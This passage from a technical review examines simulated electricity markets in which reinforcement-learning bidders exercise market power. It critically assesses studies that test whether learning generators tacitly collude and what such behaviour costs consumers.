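Under the three fixed strategies, the same plants run at the same cost, because demand does not respond to price and an equal percentage markup leaves the order of the bids unchanged. The whole price increase becomes profit. Doubling the markup therefore doubles the gain over truthful bidding, from about £296,000 to £591,000.

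The middle markup is the more useful comparison for the learned bids, because the network bids at that markup when its output is zero. The learned bids earned £92,000 a day more, but their interval includes the middle-markup result. Their interval is about 18 times as wide as the middle markup's, which shows how much the outcome depended on the seed.

Pan and colleagues nevertheless report that the difference is significant (p < 0.0001). Their test randomly flips the signs of 150 paired differences, one for each seed and day, and counts how often the average is at least as large as the observed one. But the 30 days for each seed all test the same trained policy. Flipping the signs of the five seeds' averages instead would allow only 32 combinations, so the two-sided p-value could not fall below about 0.06. The test is good evidence that these five policies earned more than the middle markup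 on average, but much weaker evidence that another training run would.

Two other results are better evidence that the companies learned something. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index of their sales was 5,384, compared with about 5,660 under each fixed strategy. Limits on how quickly plants could change output were binding in 35% of half-hours instead of 58%. The learned bids therefore changed which plants ran, which an equal markup could not do. This may also help explain why the companies earned more than with the middle markup even though the price at high demand was lower. However, those prices come from a single representative day.

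The ranking of the four strategies stayed the same when the researchers raised demand by 10% or cut wind generation by 5%. A company that bids the maximum while its rivals bid less can lose sales to them, so earning less than the maximum-markup profit does not mean that the companies were deliberately giving up profit.

### The British day-ahead market

*PowerMarketJax* tests the same kind of learner on a much larger grid. Pan and colleagues used a 29-point model of the British network with 66 generators, each bidding for itself. Using a year of British demand data, from July 2023 to July 2024, they trained the agents on 329 days and tested them on the other 36. Each agent bid a single multiple of its cost, between 1 and 2, for its whole output in all 24 hours.

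This form of bid is restrictive because a generator cannot, for example, bid high only in the hours when demand is greatest. Xu and colleagues argue that such simplified bids make a simulation less realistic and weaken its conclusions. The simulated plants are also all nuclear, coal or gas, with no wind farms, so the results are not estimates for the actual British market.

The researchers compared four types of independent learner, two using PPO and two using SAC. In one version of each algorithm, all generators shared a single neural network trained on their pooled experience, and in the other, each generator had its own. After about 102,000 simulated days, the average bid was close to 1.5 times cost for all four types.

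Over the 36 test days, the shared PPO network raised total profits by £643 million compared with truthful bidding, and the separate PPO networks raised them by £917 million. Both figures are averages of three training runs. The researchers also tested PPO on two other grids.

| Grid | Generators | Highest bid allowed | Price ÷ truthful price, shared PPO | Price ÷ truthful price, separate PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
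| Britain | 66 | 2 × cost | 1.50 | 1.56 |
| RTS-GMLC, a standard test grid | 73 | 1.4 × cost | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| Australia | 151 | 2 × cost | 1.23 | 1.29 |

The price was higher than under truthful bidding on every test day on all three grids. Production costs changed by less than 1%, so almost all of the extra profit came from customers paying more. The cost change is too small to interpret, because the simulator cleared the British market approximately, which typically made production about 2% more expensive than the cheapest possible schedule.

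### What the generators could gain together

The researchers then tested how higher bids would affect profits. When all 66 generators bid the same multiple of cost, total profit matched the learned level at about 1.5 and kept rising up to the limit of 2. When one generator at a time raised its bid and the others kept the bids learned by the shared PPO network, profit peaked at a bid of about 1.5 to 1.7 times cost but never exceeded the learned level.

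Pan and colleagues offer two reasons why the learners missed the joint gain. The first is that each generator learns only from its own profit. The 14 nuclear units are among the 16 cheapest plants, whose combined capacity of 19.2 GW is below demand in almost every hour. A nuclear unit that raises its bid alone therefore almost never changes the price, even though all generators would benefit if everyone bid higher.

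The second reason is that the generators almost never try high bids at the same time. Even if each had a 50% chance of bidding above 1.5 times cost on any day, all 66 would do so on the same day only once in about 7 × 10¹⁹ days.

More exploration would not remove the first obstacle. A generator that tried a high bid on a day when all the others did too would earn more, but mostly because of the others' bids. The missed profit is what a cartel could earn, so a generator can miss it and still have found its own best bid. A company that owned several plants would capture more of the benefit from raising all its bids, so simulations that treat every plant as a separate company probably understate market power.

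The joint gain also depends on fixed demand. Customers in the simulation buy the same amount at double the price, so generators as a group lose no sales by bidding higher. If customers bought less as the price rose, the gain from a joint increase would be smaller and total profit might peak below the limit.

### Why £917 million can exceed £697 million

Pan and colleagues report that total profit rises to £697 million when every generator bids twice its cost. This is puzzling, because the separate PPO networks apparently gained £917 million with lower bids. Pan and colleagues do not reconcile the two figures in the paper's appendix.

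Most likely, £697 million is total profit, while £643 million and £917 million are increases over truthful bidding. The paper describes them this way. An increase of £697 million also would not fit the arithmetic, because if bidding 1.5 times cost raises profits by about £643 million, bidding twice cost should raise them by about twice as much, as it did in the five-company market.

The table shows the figures under this interpretation. The middle two gains and the last total are reported values, and the others are calculated from them.

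| Bids | Gain over truthful | Total profit over 36 days |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0 | about −£589 million |
| Shared PPO | £643 million | about £54 million |
| Separate PPO | £917 million | about £328 million |
| All at twice cost | about £1,286 million | £697 million |

A large loss under truthful bidding is plausible because these generators pay to start their plants and keep them running, and the simulated market does not compensate them if the energy price fails to cover those costs. In the reserve market simulation on the same grid, the average generator lost about £106,000 a day early in one learner's training, or about £7 million a day for all 66. If truthful bidding does produce such a loss, the shared PPO network achieved half of the gain available from bidding at twice cost, and the separate networks achieved about 71%.

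By the same arithmetic, a price 1.56 times its truthful level should add about £720 million to profits, but profits rose by £917 million. The difference may arise because the price ratio is an average weighted by where customers use electricity, while generators receive the price at their own location. If the separate networks raised prices more where most plants are, profits would rise by more than the average price suggests. This explanation is a guess, though the separate networks' markups did vary widely between plants.

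### Did the agents learn to bid 1.5 times cost?

The British average of 1.5 is exactly the middle of the permitted range. On the RTS-GMLC grid, the highest permitted bid is 1.4 times cost, so the middle is 1.2, and the average learned bids were 1.19 and 1.21. The most profitable bids are very unlikely to be in the middle of the range on both grids.

Training reduced profits on the RTS-GMLC and Australian grids. Pan and colleagues explain that all generators started with bids near the middle of the range, which amounted to a joint markup. Those that set the price then learned to bid closer to cost, because a generator lost sales if it alone kept its bid high. Prices fell during training but were still above the truthful level at the end. Comparing these final prices only with those under truthful bids would wrongly suggest that the agents had learned to raise prices.

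The evidence for Britain is more mixed. The shared PPO network's bids rose to about 1.7 times cost during training before returning to 1.5, so they did not simply stay where they began. In the one-at-a-time test, no generator could gain by bidding higher. But a plant that rarely sets the price may earn the same over a wide range of bids, which would give it little incentive to move from its starting bid.

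The reported day-ahead gains are all relative to truthful bidding, so they don't show how much the agents gained from training. A further test would be to raise the bid limit to 3 times cost. If the average bid moved to 2 times cost, the range of allowed bids would be determining the result.

### The real-time market

In the real-time market, where generators bid again every half-hour, training clearly moved bids towards cost. The 30 generators turned on by the day-ahead schedule began with average bids of 1.48 to 1.61 times cost.

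| Learner | Average bid after training |
|---|---|
| Shared PPO | 1.04 × cost |
| Separate PPO | 1.24 × cost |
| Shared SAC | 1.40 × cost |
| Separate SAC | 1.39 × cost |

There is little to gain from a high bid in this market because so little electricity trades in it. Demand in a typical half-hour differed from the hourly schedule by 214 MW, less than 1% of average demand. Pan and colleagues let each of the 30 generators try 21 different bids while the others bid truthfully. For 19 of them, the truthful bid was the most profitable, and none could gain more than $0.23 million a day. At twice cost, 27 of the 30 lost money, by as much as $8.0 million a day. Nearly all the profit they lost went to the generators that replaced them. (The paper gives these amounts in dollars, although it uses pounds for most other results on the British grid.)

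Raising every bid by the same percentage also did little to help the generators. The electricity they buy back in one half of an hour roughly equals the extra they sell in the other half, so a higher real-time price moves money between generators without adding much to their total profit.

The other three learners earned more in total than they would have with truthful bids, but Pan and colleagues attribute this to the varied bids that the untrained networks happened to make. The remaining markups of 24–40% should therefore not be read as strategies the agents had discovered. The varied bids changed which plants ran and lowered the system's costs. Truthful bids would normally give the cheapest schedule, but the simulated operator plans only one half-hour at a time, so the cheapest choice now may leave plants badly placed for the next half-hour.

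The 36 generators that were never on are an especially clear test, because they had nothing to learn from when their bids could not affect their profits.

| Learner | Average bid of idle plants before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Separate PPO | 1.48 × cost | 1.49 × cost |
| Separate SAC | 1.50 × cost | 1.51 × cost |
| Shared PPO | 1.52 × cost | 1.03 × cost |
| Shared SAC | 1.57 × cost | 1.47 × cost |

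The idle plants' bids hardly changed with separate networks, but they moved with a shared network because other plants' experience changed it. Neither a bid of 1.49 nor one of 1.03 is evidence of an idle plant's incentives. The same problem could affect any generator whose bid rarely matters, including the nuclear units in the day-ahead market.

### The reserve market

The third simulation adds reserves, capacity that generators keep available in case another plant fails or demand changes suddenly. The operator buys two types, one that must respond within 10 minutes and one within 30, and needs enough of each to cover 5% of forecast demand. Generators offer reserves and energy together. In the truthful benchmark, they offer reserves at a price of zero.

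When only one generator raised its reserve offer to £150/MWh, its profit usually didn't change, because the operator could buy from others. The largest gain was £0.08 million a day and the largest loss was £0.32 million. When all 66 generators raised their offers to £150/MWh, the operator had no cheaper alternative, and their total profits rose by £9.05 million a day. Production costs were almost unchanged, so the gain was a transfer from the buyers of reserve to the generators.

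The learned bids earned £0.56–3.69 million a day more than truthful bids, but untrained networks, which made random reserve offers, already earned £2–4.5 million more. Comparing only with truthful bids makes all four learners appear to have exploited the market, even though no learner on the British grid improved on its own untrained network. The shared PPO network earned £3.95 million a day less than its untrained version. Most of the learners' extra profit over truthful bids came from energy, and only £0.51–1.63 million came from reserve payments.

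Comparing the simulated bids with truthful bids measures their effect on the market, but measuring what training contributed requires a comparison with the bids of untrained agents. The reserve bids, for example, raised profits, although the agents were already making them before training.

### One learner among truthful rivals

An older approach lets only one bidder learn while all others bid their cost. *Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies* used this approach in 2020 to study how much capacity a company must control before it can raise British prices. The simulation modelled the 2018 market with 60 companies and 1,085 plants, but no limits on power line capacity. The learner used DDPG and could bid anything from zero to £600/MWh, including below its cost.

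The paper tested seven individual companies and five groups, ranging in size from Ørsted (2,739 MW) to a group of six companies (46,929 MW). Each group acted as a single bidder, so the group tests represent a merger or a working cartel and do not show whether separate companies would learn to cooperate.

According to the abstract, prices began to rise by about 25% once a strategic bidder controlled more than about 11% of capacity, and rose "exponentially" above about 35%. In the detailed results, average prices were £70–100/MWh when the bidder's share was below about 35% and £170–220/MWh when it was above. A price cap of £150 largely removed the difference between small and large bidders.

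The thresholds are imprecise. The paper gives the higher one as 30,000 MW in one passage and 25,000 MW in another, but equates both with about 35% of capacity. Its percentages imply a total capacity of roughly 88,000 MW. On that basis, the cases on either side of the lower threshold controlled about 10% and 17% of capacity, and those on either side of the higher one about 27% and 36%, so each threshold could lie anywhere between its two cases. The results also show a jump in price, and twelve cases are too few to establish exponential growth.

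The lower threshold is particularly doubtful. The paper suggests that random variation in training might explain the range of £70–100, and at one point concludes that a company has no market power below 35%. The reported computing time of about 33 hours for each of the twelve cases suggests one training run per case. If so, the effect of a company's size can't be separated from that of the random seed.

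The largest group mostly bid either £600 or zero, which makes sense for a bidder that uses some plants to set the price and the rest to sell as much as possible. But the smallest company bid £600 even more often, which raises another doubt about the learned bids. Its reward was the average market price, which a small company can rarely affect, so it may have had as little to learn from as the idle plants in *PowerMarketJax*. Allowing bids below cost doesn't remove the bias either, because a range of £0–600 still leaves much more room for errors above a typical plant's cost than below it.

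With a single learner, the researcher knows what the rivals are doing, so training is more stable and the result is easier to interpret. But truthful rivals can make market power look smaller or larger than it would be if everyone learned. In the three-generator market with a cap of €100, A's best bid against truthful rivals produces a price of €49. If B and C had learned to bid €60 and €70, A would bid €69 and the price would be higher. With the usual cap of €115, A bids the cap against truthful rivals, but it would do better to bid its cost if B had learned to bid €49.

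### One agent in four markets

Real generators can sell in several markets, and the best bid in one may depend on what they expect to earn in another. In *Exploring Market Designs for Enhanced Flexibility Procurement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a study from Delft University of Technology and the Austrian Institute of Technology, Zobernig, Fanta and colleagues (2025) trained one agent to bid in four markets on a six-point grid. They point out that conventional equilibrium models usually cover two markets and a single period because the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

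The first check of the agent used a two-market case with a known equilibrium. The day-ahead auction ignored line limits, and the operator then paid plants to change their output wherever a line was overloaded (redispatch). The agent found the same strategy as the equilibrium model and earned 99.8% of the equilibrium profit.

Most of that profit came from a strategy called inc-dec gaming, which can involve bidding below cost. Suppose a plant behind a full transmission line has a marginal cost of €50 per MWh and the day-ahead price is €45. The plant bids €40 and sells at €45. The operator then needs the plant to reduce output and lets it buy back the sale at €20. The plant earns €25 per MWh without generating anything. Bidders in a simulation that did not allow bids below cost could not learn this version of the strategy, and its cost to customers could not be measured from the day-ahead price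 alone.

Zobernig and colleagues then added two markets for balancing the grid, one that pays plants to keep capacity available and one that pays for the energy they deliver. They trained the agent in stages, first on balancing, then on redispatch and finally on all four markets, with the day-ahead market included throughout. This agent earned considerably more than one trained on all four markets from the start with the same amount of training. The second agent had therefore missed profitable strategies, so its profits would have understated the opportunity for market power.

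The researchers compared the agent with earlier versions of itself, since they had no known optimum for the four-market case. Truthful bidding would be a poor benchmark because redispatch and balancing capacity were pay-as-bid, and even a company without market power would bid above cost in those markets.

That comparison becomes ambiguous when the market rules change. In a second four-market simulation, the operator could also use reserved balancing capacity to relieve full lines. The agent earned slightly less than before, although Zobernig and colleagues believed it could in theory have earned more. They suggest that the extra flexibility made it harder for the agent to connect its bids with their results. Without a calculated equilibrium, it is hard to tell whether the new rules limited market power or the agent had not learned to exploit them.

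## Tests for tacit collusion among learning generators

A price of €115 in the three-generator market can be an ordinary one-shot equilibrium when demand is 150 MW. When demand is 110 MW, the same price means that some generator could raise its immediate profit by undercutting its rivals but does not. The generators may be avoiding retaliation, as in tacit collusion, or they may be poorly trained programs that have never learned that undercutting is profitable. Bids, prices and profits can be identical under both explanations. The difference appears only when one generator cuts its price, because colluding rivals would retaliate and poorly trained ones might keep bidding as before.

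### Sellers that punish price cuts

Researchers can run this experiment on trained programs by taking control of one of them. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) does this in a simulated market for two similar products. Each seller used Q-learning, chose among 15 prices and remembered both prices from the previous round. After training, the sellers' profits were 70–90% of the way from the one-shot Nash level to the monopoly level, depending on the learning settings.

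The researchers then forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. On average, the rival cut its own price in the next round, and both sellers gradually returned to their old prices, mostly within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and cost the seller 3–4% of its discounted profits on average. When the forced cut was small, both sellers went even lower in the next round. This looks like punishment, because sellers that were just drifting back to their usual prices would not first move further away from them.

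Calvano and colleagues also checked what happened when collusion was impossible or pointless. Sellers without memory cannot react to a price cut, and they earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. When the discount factor, which measures sellers' patience, fell from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain fell from about 85% of the possible maximum to 16%. It then rose a little as the factor fell further, which the theory does not predict. The researchers attribute this rise to the discount factor also changing how quickly new experience replaces old, which affects how well the sellers learn.

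Liang, Guo and colleagues (2020) applied the patience experiment to electricity in *Agent-Based Modeling in Electricity Market Using Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithm*. They trained generators with DDPG and studied how their discount factors affected the market outcome, partly because tacit collusion had been hard to see in game-theoretic models. But the discount factor also affects learning, so a price that changes with it is not enough to establish collusion.

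### Profits above every Nash equilibrium

In *The emerging threat of artificial intelligence on competition in liberalized electricity markets*, Esmaeili Aliabadi and Chan (2022) studied bidders that learned with a neural-network form of Q-learning. They counted an outcome as collusive if every generator made a higher profit than it would in any Nash equilibrium.

This definition separates collusion from unilateral market power well. At 150 MW in the three-generator market, B earns €5,100 in the €115 equilibrium, the most it can earn, so no outcome counts as collusive. At 110 MW, A earns at most €2,900, B at most €1,140 and C nothing in any equilibrium in fixed bids. If all three bid €115, A earns €4,750, B €2,550 and C €1,950, so that outcome counts as collusive.

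The definition would count the €115 bids as collusion even if the three programs had never learned anything and bid that price only because their programmer had chosen it as the starting bid. It also requires researchers to find every equilibrium, so it works only for very simple markets.

### Four generators on a seven-point grid

In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (August 2026), Jakub Seredyński and Georgios Tsaousoglou of the Technical University of Denmark adapt Esmaeili Aliabadi and Chan's grid but test the generators' behaviour instead. The grid has seven points, or buses, and four generators. The researchers used three sets of marginal costs, in euros per MWh.

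| Generator | Capacity | Equal costs | Medium differences | Large differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 42 MW | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| G2 | 35 MW | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| G5 | 40 MW | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| G6 | 40 MW | 20 | 10 | 1 |

Demand is 66, 85 or 96 MW. Without limits on the power lines, no generator is pivotal, and any two of the four can meet the lowest demand. Line limits can make a generator indispensable to customers in one part of the grid. The 18 simulated scenarios cover every combination of demand and costs, with and without line limits. Within each scenario, only the bids change from round to round.

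A generator divides its capacity into 12 equal blocks and chooses one number, β, which sets how steeply its offer rises. It offers block s at

bid = c + β × (s − 0.5) / 12

where c is its marginal cost. With a cost of €20 and a β of 120, it offers the first block at €25 and the last at €135. β can be anything from 0 to 4,000, so no bid can be below cost.

After each round, an agent saw its own output and profit and the price at every point on the grid, but not its rivals' bids. It could use a record of recent rounds when choosing its next bid. The agents learned with TD3, a refinement of DDPG, using centralised training and a discount factor of 0.99. Each scenario ran for 100,000 rounds, or more than 11 years of hourly auctions. The agents bid at random for the first 4,000 rounds, then explored less and less. The results were measured over the last 10,000 rounds.

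Without line limits, markups were modest and showed no clear pattern. With line limits, they were much larger and tended to rise when demand was higher or costs were more alike. To choose scenarios for further testing, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou looked for stable prices and for bids that were not stuck at the bid limit. They also required that some generator could gain by changing its bid while its rivals kept theirs. They measured this gain by dividing the optimality deficit described earlier by the profit from the learned bid.

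Three scenarios remained, all with line limits. One had low demand and medium cost differences, another had low demand and large cost differences, and the third had medium demand and large cost differences.

### Forcing one generator to compete

In the first test, the researchers took control of one trained generator. In each round, they had it submit the bid that would be most profitable if its rivals repeated their latest bids. The rivals continued to bid as they had learned. The test was positive if the rivals lowered their bids, reduced the deviating generator's profit and then gradually returned to their old bids.

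With low demand and large cost differences, all three rivals reacted in this way when G1 deviated. With medium cost differences, G5 and G6 reacted strongly, but G2 hardly changed its bids. The researchers suggest that G2 could leave the punishment to the other two. G5 was cheaper in this scenario and G6 had more spare output to offer, so they could hurt G1 without G2's help. When G5 deviated in the medium-demand scenario, its rivals showed no comparable reaction and it kept its extra profit.

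This is the most direct evidence of collusion in the study, but the choice of generator matters. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) shows how a single forced price cut can mislead. In its example, two firms can each charge a high or a low price. Both charge the high price unless firm 1 undercut firm 2 in the previous round.

If a researcher forces firm 1 to cut its price once, both firms charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high one. Unless firm 1 heavily discounts the future, the cut costs it money, as it would if firm 2 were punishing it. But if firm 2 cuts its price, firm 1 does not respond, so firm 2 could profitably undercut it in every round. The high price is therefore not an equilibrium, even though testing only firm 1 would suggest that it is.

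Seredyński and Tsaousoglou report only one deviating generator per scenario, G1 in both low-demand scenarios and G5 in the medium-demand one, so the negative result could also reflect the choice of generator. To rule this out, they would have to force each generator to deviate in turn.

### Why bids stayed high without memory

For the second test, the researchers retrained the agents with very little memory and a very low discount factor. They expected bids to fall, but some rose, others fell, and those in the medium-demand scenario stayed close to their original level. When they repeated the forced deviation, however, agents in the two low-demand scenarios no longer reacted to it.

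Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute the persistently high bids to the line limits, which gave generators market power with or without memory, much as A has at 150 MW. Demand and costs were also constant, so an agent could settle on a high bid without a record of past prices. To punish a rival, however, an agent needs memory to detect that the rival has changed its bid, and patience to accept a lower profit now for a chance of restoring high prices.

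The researchers count this test as evidence of collusion in the low-demand scenarios, but it adds little to the first one. An agent without memory cannot respond to a rival's latest bid for any reason, including an ordinary attempt to win back lost sales. The reaction's disappearance therefore shows that it depended on memory or patience, but not that it was a punishment. Removing only the patience would have been more informative.

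Line limits cannot fully explain why the high bids persisted. In each selected scenario, some generator could have earned more in a single round by changing its original bid. A patient generator might hold back for fear of retaliation, but an impatient one has no reason to. Where the retrained agents settled on nearly the same bids as the original agents, some of them had probably failed to find their best bid. Calculating the gain from deviating for the retrained agents as well would test this.

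### Switching to best responses

In the third test, the researchers started from the learned bids and switched to iterative best response. They checked whether profits rose for the first generators to deviate and later fell below the learned level, which would mean that undercutting is profitable at first but leaves the generators worse off once everyone competes. This happened in both low-demand scenarios but not in the medium-demand one. In the low-demand scenario with large cost differences, however, the final profits were only generally lower.

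| | Low demand, large cost differences | Low demand, medium cost differences | Medium demand, large cost differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviating generator | G1 | G1 | G5 |
| Rivals' reaction | All three cut bids, then return | G5 and G6 cut bids, then return | No clear reaction |
| Bids with little memory or patience | No consistent fall | No consistent fall | Close to original |
| Reaction with little memory or patience | Disappears | Disappears | Still none |
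| Profits after best responses | Generally lower | Lower for all | No consistent pattern |
| Researchers' verdict | Consistent with collusion | Consistent with collusion | Structural market power |

"Structural market power" here means unilateral market power that comes from the limits of the grid.

Poorly trained agents could also pass the third test. The three programs that bid €115 at 110 MW only because that was their starting bid would pass, since A could double its profit by undercutting, but each would end up earning less than before if all three then kept undercutting one another. The test is also easier to pass because the researchers had already selected scenarios with a profitable deviation. Most of the evidence for collusion therefore comes from the reactions in the first test.

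### How far the seven-bus results reach

Two positive results out of three cannot be used to estimate how often learning generators collude, because the researchers tested only the most suspicious scenarios and left the other 15 untested. The grid was also designed to allow strong collusive equilibria. The researchers do not report repeating the training with different random seeds, so another run might have produced different reactions. They judged the reactions from the shape of the bid and profit curves and set no numerical threshold for what counted as punishment.

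Centralised training is another limitation, because the critics' access to information about the whole market may have helped the agents settle on compatible strategies. The agents also used the same algorithm with the same settings. Repeating the study with independent learners would show how much this mattered.

Fixed demand makes an undercut unusually easy to detect. Once the agents had stopped exploring, only a change in a rival's bid could cause the price to fall, whereas real generators can rarely rule out other causes.

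The ban on bids below cost skews learning errors towards higher bids, as in the larger simulations. But it also prevents generators from punishing a rival by selling at a loss, so it may make collusion harder to sustain.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou argue that limiting each agent to choosing one number also made collusion harder to find, because agents with more freedom could still use the same strategies. Such agents could do so, but would not necessarily learn to. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) simulated Q-learning sellers that took turns setting prices. When they had few prices to choose from, they could settle on collusive equilibria. With more prices, they increasingly moved through cycles, although prices stayed above the competitive level. Restricting bids may therefore make it easier for agents to coordinate.

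The researchers call their results an alarm bell rather than conclusive evidence. But the study shows that, on the same grid and with the same learning algorithm, a learned high price can come with retaliation in one scenario but not in another.

### High profits from poor exploration

In *Collusion by mistake*, Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) offer a simpler explanation for many apparently collusive results: the programs stop exploring too soon. They prove that this can happen to two Q-learners that have no memory and so cannot punish each other.

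den Boer and colleagues' two-price market can illustrate the mechanism. Each seller earns 0.34 if both charge the high price and 0.22 if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 0.37 and its rival earns 0.12. Suppose both sellers happened to try the low price in the same rounds and the high price in the same rounds. Their tables then list about 0.22 for the low price and 0.34 for the high one, so both choose the high price. One of them would discover the 0.37 if it tried the low price again while its rival charged the high one. If exploration has nearly stopped, it may never do so.

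In Abada and colleagues' model, the learners do not end up cooperating if they keep exploring at a constant rate forever, but they may never learn to compete if exploration fades too quickly. The researchers then simulated sellers that chose quantities and remembered the previous round. These sellers cooperated less when the final exploration rate was 10% than when it was 1% or 0.1%. Apparent collusion disappeared when the researchers replaced Q-learning with more sophisticated methods, including an actor-critic method. The actor-critic program consistently earned more than Q-learning when the two competed, so a company would have a reason to switch.

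Calvano and colleagues' results are hard to explain by poor exploration alone. In their main experiment, each seller's strategy was a best response to the other's in about half of the sessions, and the average loss from imperfect choices was only about 0.2% of profits. Profits also tended to be higher when the programs explored more. Some of the disagreement with Abada and colleagues may come from how the two groups varied exploration. Calvano and colleagues changed how slowly it faded to zero, while Abada and colleagues changed its final rate.

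Battery owners buy electricity when the price is low and sell it when the price is high, but each megawatt-hour they move narrows the gap between the two prices. They can therefore collude by leaving their batteries partly idle. Suppose two owners face a gap of €40 per MWh, which shrinks by €1 for each megawatt-hour they move in total. If each moves 10 MWh, the gap is €20 and each earns €200. Either could earn €225 by moving 15 MWh while the other still moved 10. In the one-shot equilibrium, each moves about 13 MWh and earns about €178.

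In a study published in a journal in 2023 as *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, Abada and Lambin (2020) trained battery operators that knew only past market prices and their own profits. The operators quickly learned to make decisions that looked collusive, without communicating. Abada and Lambin argue that imperfect exploration could be the cause. They also found that a regulator could improve the outcome by requiring decentralised learning or intervening during training. This is another reason to repeat the seven-bus study without a central critic.

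### How long collusion takes to learn

The other main objection is that Q-learning takes too long to matter. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle in a typical case, which is 97 years of hourly auctions. The wait could be much longer in a day-ahead market, because generators submit bids for the whole day at once and cannot respond to an undercut until the next day's auction.

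den Boer and colleagues traced part of the delay to exploration. A seller cannot usefully reward or punish a rival that chooses its prices at random, so collusive strategies become stable only once random choices are rare. In one of their two-price simulations, the most robust of these strategies became an equilibrium after about 12,300 rounds. A seller using it charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price in the previous round, and the low price otherwise. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), the most successful Q-learners also used this strategy, called win-stay, lose-shift.

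About 43% of den Boer and colleagues' simulations ended in a collusive equilibrium, but both sellers were charging the high price about 75% of the time by the end, which means many of the high prices were not backed by effective punishment.

They also point out that the programs reach collusion too late for it to add much to their training objective, total discounted profit. With a discount factor of 0.95, profits after the first 165 rounds make up less than 0.1% of that total. With the seven-bus study's discount factor of 0.99, the same is true after roughly 700 rounds if profits are steady, but training lasted 100,000 rounds.

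This objection applies to the programs' settings more than to the companies' interests. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, calculates that with a discount factor of 0.99 per half-hour, a profit one year away would be worth about 10⁻⁷⁷ of the same profit today. No company is that impatient. But raising the discount factor doesn't solve the problem for Q-learning, because collusive equilibria disappeared in den Boer and colleagues' simulations as the discount factor approached 1.

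Calvano and colleagues reply that prices begin to rise long before learning ends, and that companies could train their programs in a simulator first. Pan and colleagues' electricity simulator can run 27,000 rounds a second, so 850,000 rounds would take about half a minute. But a company cannot train against its rivals' actual programs. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained sellers with new opponents, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% of the possible maximum. It partly recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time.

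Frick also tested whether a more modern algorithm could learn faster. He used a form of SAC that maximises average profit, and so needs no discount factor, in the same kind of two-seller market. The sellers could reach collusive prices in about 50,000 rounds, or nearly six years if each round is an hour. In 36% of cases, they had learned punishments that made a one-round price cut unprofitable. In the other cases with high prices, the best price cut typically raised profits by only hundredths of a percent. A program can learn little from such a small gain, so prices might stay high for a long time even without punishment.

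Other modern algorithms have behaved more competitively. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared table-based Q-learning with PPO and a neural-network form of Q-learning in several two-seller markets. Table-based Q-learning tended to produce the most collusion, while the other two generally settled closer to the Nash price. They also soon outperformed Q-learners that had already finished training, and competition between two different neural-network methods made high prices less likely. Together with Frick's results, this suggests that collusion depends more on the particular algorithm than on how advanced it is.

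Companies using the same algorithm may collude less easily if they set it up differently. Grondin and colleagues found that when sellers' learning settings differed, it was difficult for all of them to earn more than the competitive profit. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* argues that Q-learners need so much synchronisation to collude, including the same settings, price options and starting time, that an explicit agreement would probably be necessary. This objection also applies to the seven-bus agents, which shared their algorithm, settings and starting time.

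Electricity bidders may also learn from more information than the sellers in most of these simulations. Den Boer and colleagues cite work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in which prices became competitive when programs updated their estimates for every price they could have charged, not just the one they chose. European generators can make a similar calculation from the market curves that exchanges publish. If the result carries over to electricity, bidders that use this information should be less likely to get stuck at high prices by mistake.

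## Effects on consumers and system operators

When generators bid above cost, consumers pay more. Part of the extra money is a transfer from consumers to generators, as profit. The rest is wasted on extra fuel, because expensive plants run while cheaper ones stand idle.

### Transfers and waste

The three-generator market shows how to separate the two. Demand is 150 MW for one hour, generators B and C bid their true costs, and generator A makes one of three bids.

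| Per hour | A bids €20 | A bids €49 | A bids €115 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per MWh | €30 | €49 | €115 |
| Consumers' payments | €4,500 | €7,350 | €17,250 |
| True generation cost | €3,500 | €3,600 | €5,400 |
| Generators' profits | €1,000 | €3,750 | €11,850 |
| Transfer, compared with truthful bids | – | €2,750 | €10,850 |
| Waste, compared with truthful bids | – | €100 | €1,900 |

At a price of €49, B replaces 10 MW of A's output at an extra cost of €10 per MWh. At €115, B replaces 10 MW and C replaces another 60 MW, with C's output costing €30 more per MWh than A's. These added generation costs are waste, and they make up about 4% of consumers' extra payments in the first case and 15% in the second. If B rather than A sets the €49 price, the same plants run as under truthful bidding, and the whole €2,850 that consumers pay in addition is a transfer.

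The size of a price increase therefore does not reliably indicate the amount of waste. If every bid has the same percentage markup, as in the five-company market, nothing is wasted, however high the price. The learned bids in the simulated British day-ahead market also raised prices with almost no change in production costs. Waste arises when markups differ, for example when a large company withholds cheap capacity and its smaller rivals bid at cost.

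### Consumption forgone

Most of these simulations assume that consumers buy the same amount at any price, so they leave out a third loss. When the price rises, some consumers give up electricity that is worth more to them than it costs to produce.

Suppose a factory uses 2 of the 150 MW, and electricity is worth €80 per MWh to it. At a price of €115, it shuts down. Each hour, the factory loses €160 of value and A saves €40 of fuel, a net loss of €120 on top of the €1,900 of waste. But consumers' payments and generation costs both fall, so a study that reported only these two figures would make the shutdown look like an improvement.

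Assuming fixed demand can also exaggerate the other two losses. If the factory used 3 MW, or 2% of demand, A would sell only 27 MW at the cap and earn €2,565. A would then prefer to bid €49 and earn €2,610.

*Bidding strategies for energy storage players in 100% renewable electricity market* adds producers' surplus to consumers' surplus, the difference between what customers would be willing to pay and what they do pay, and compares the total with the highest that a central operator could achieve. Transfers between producers and consumers do not change this total, but waste and forgone consumption both reduce it.

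### From the auction price to the bill

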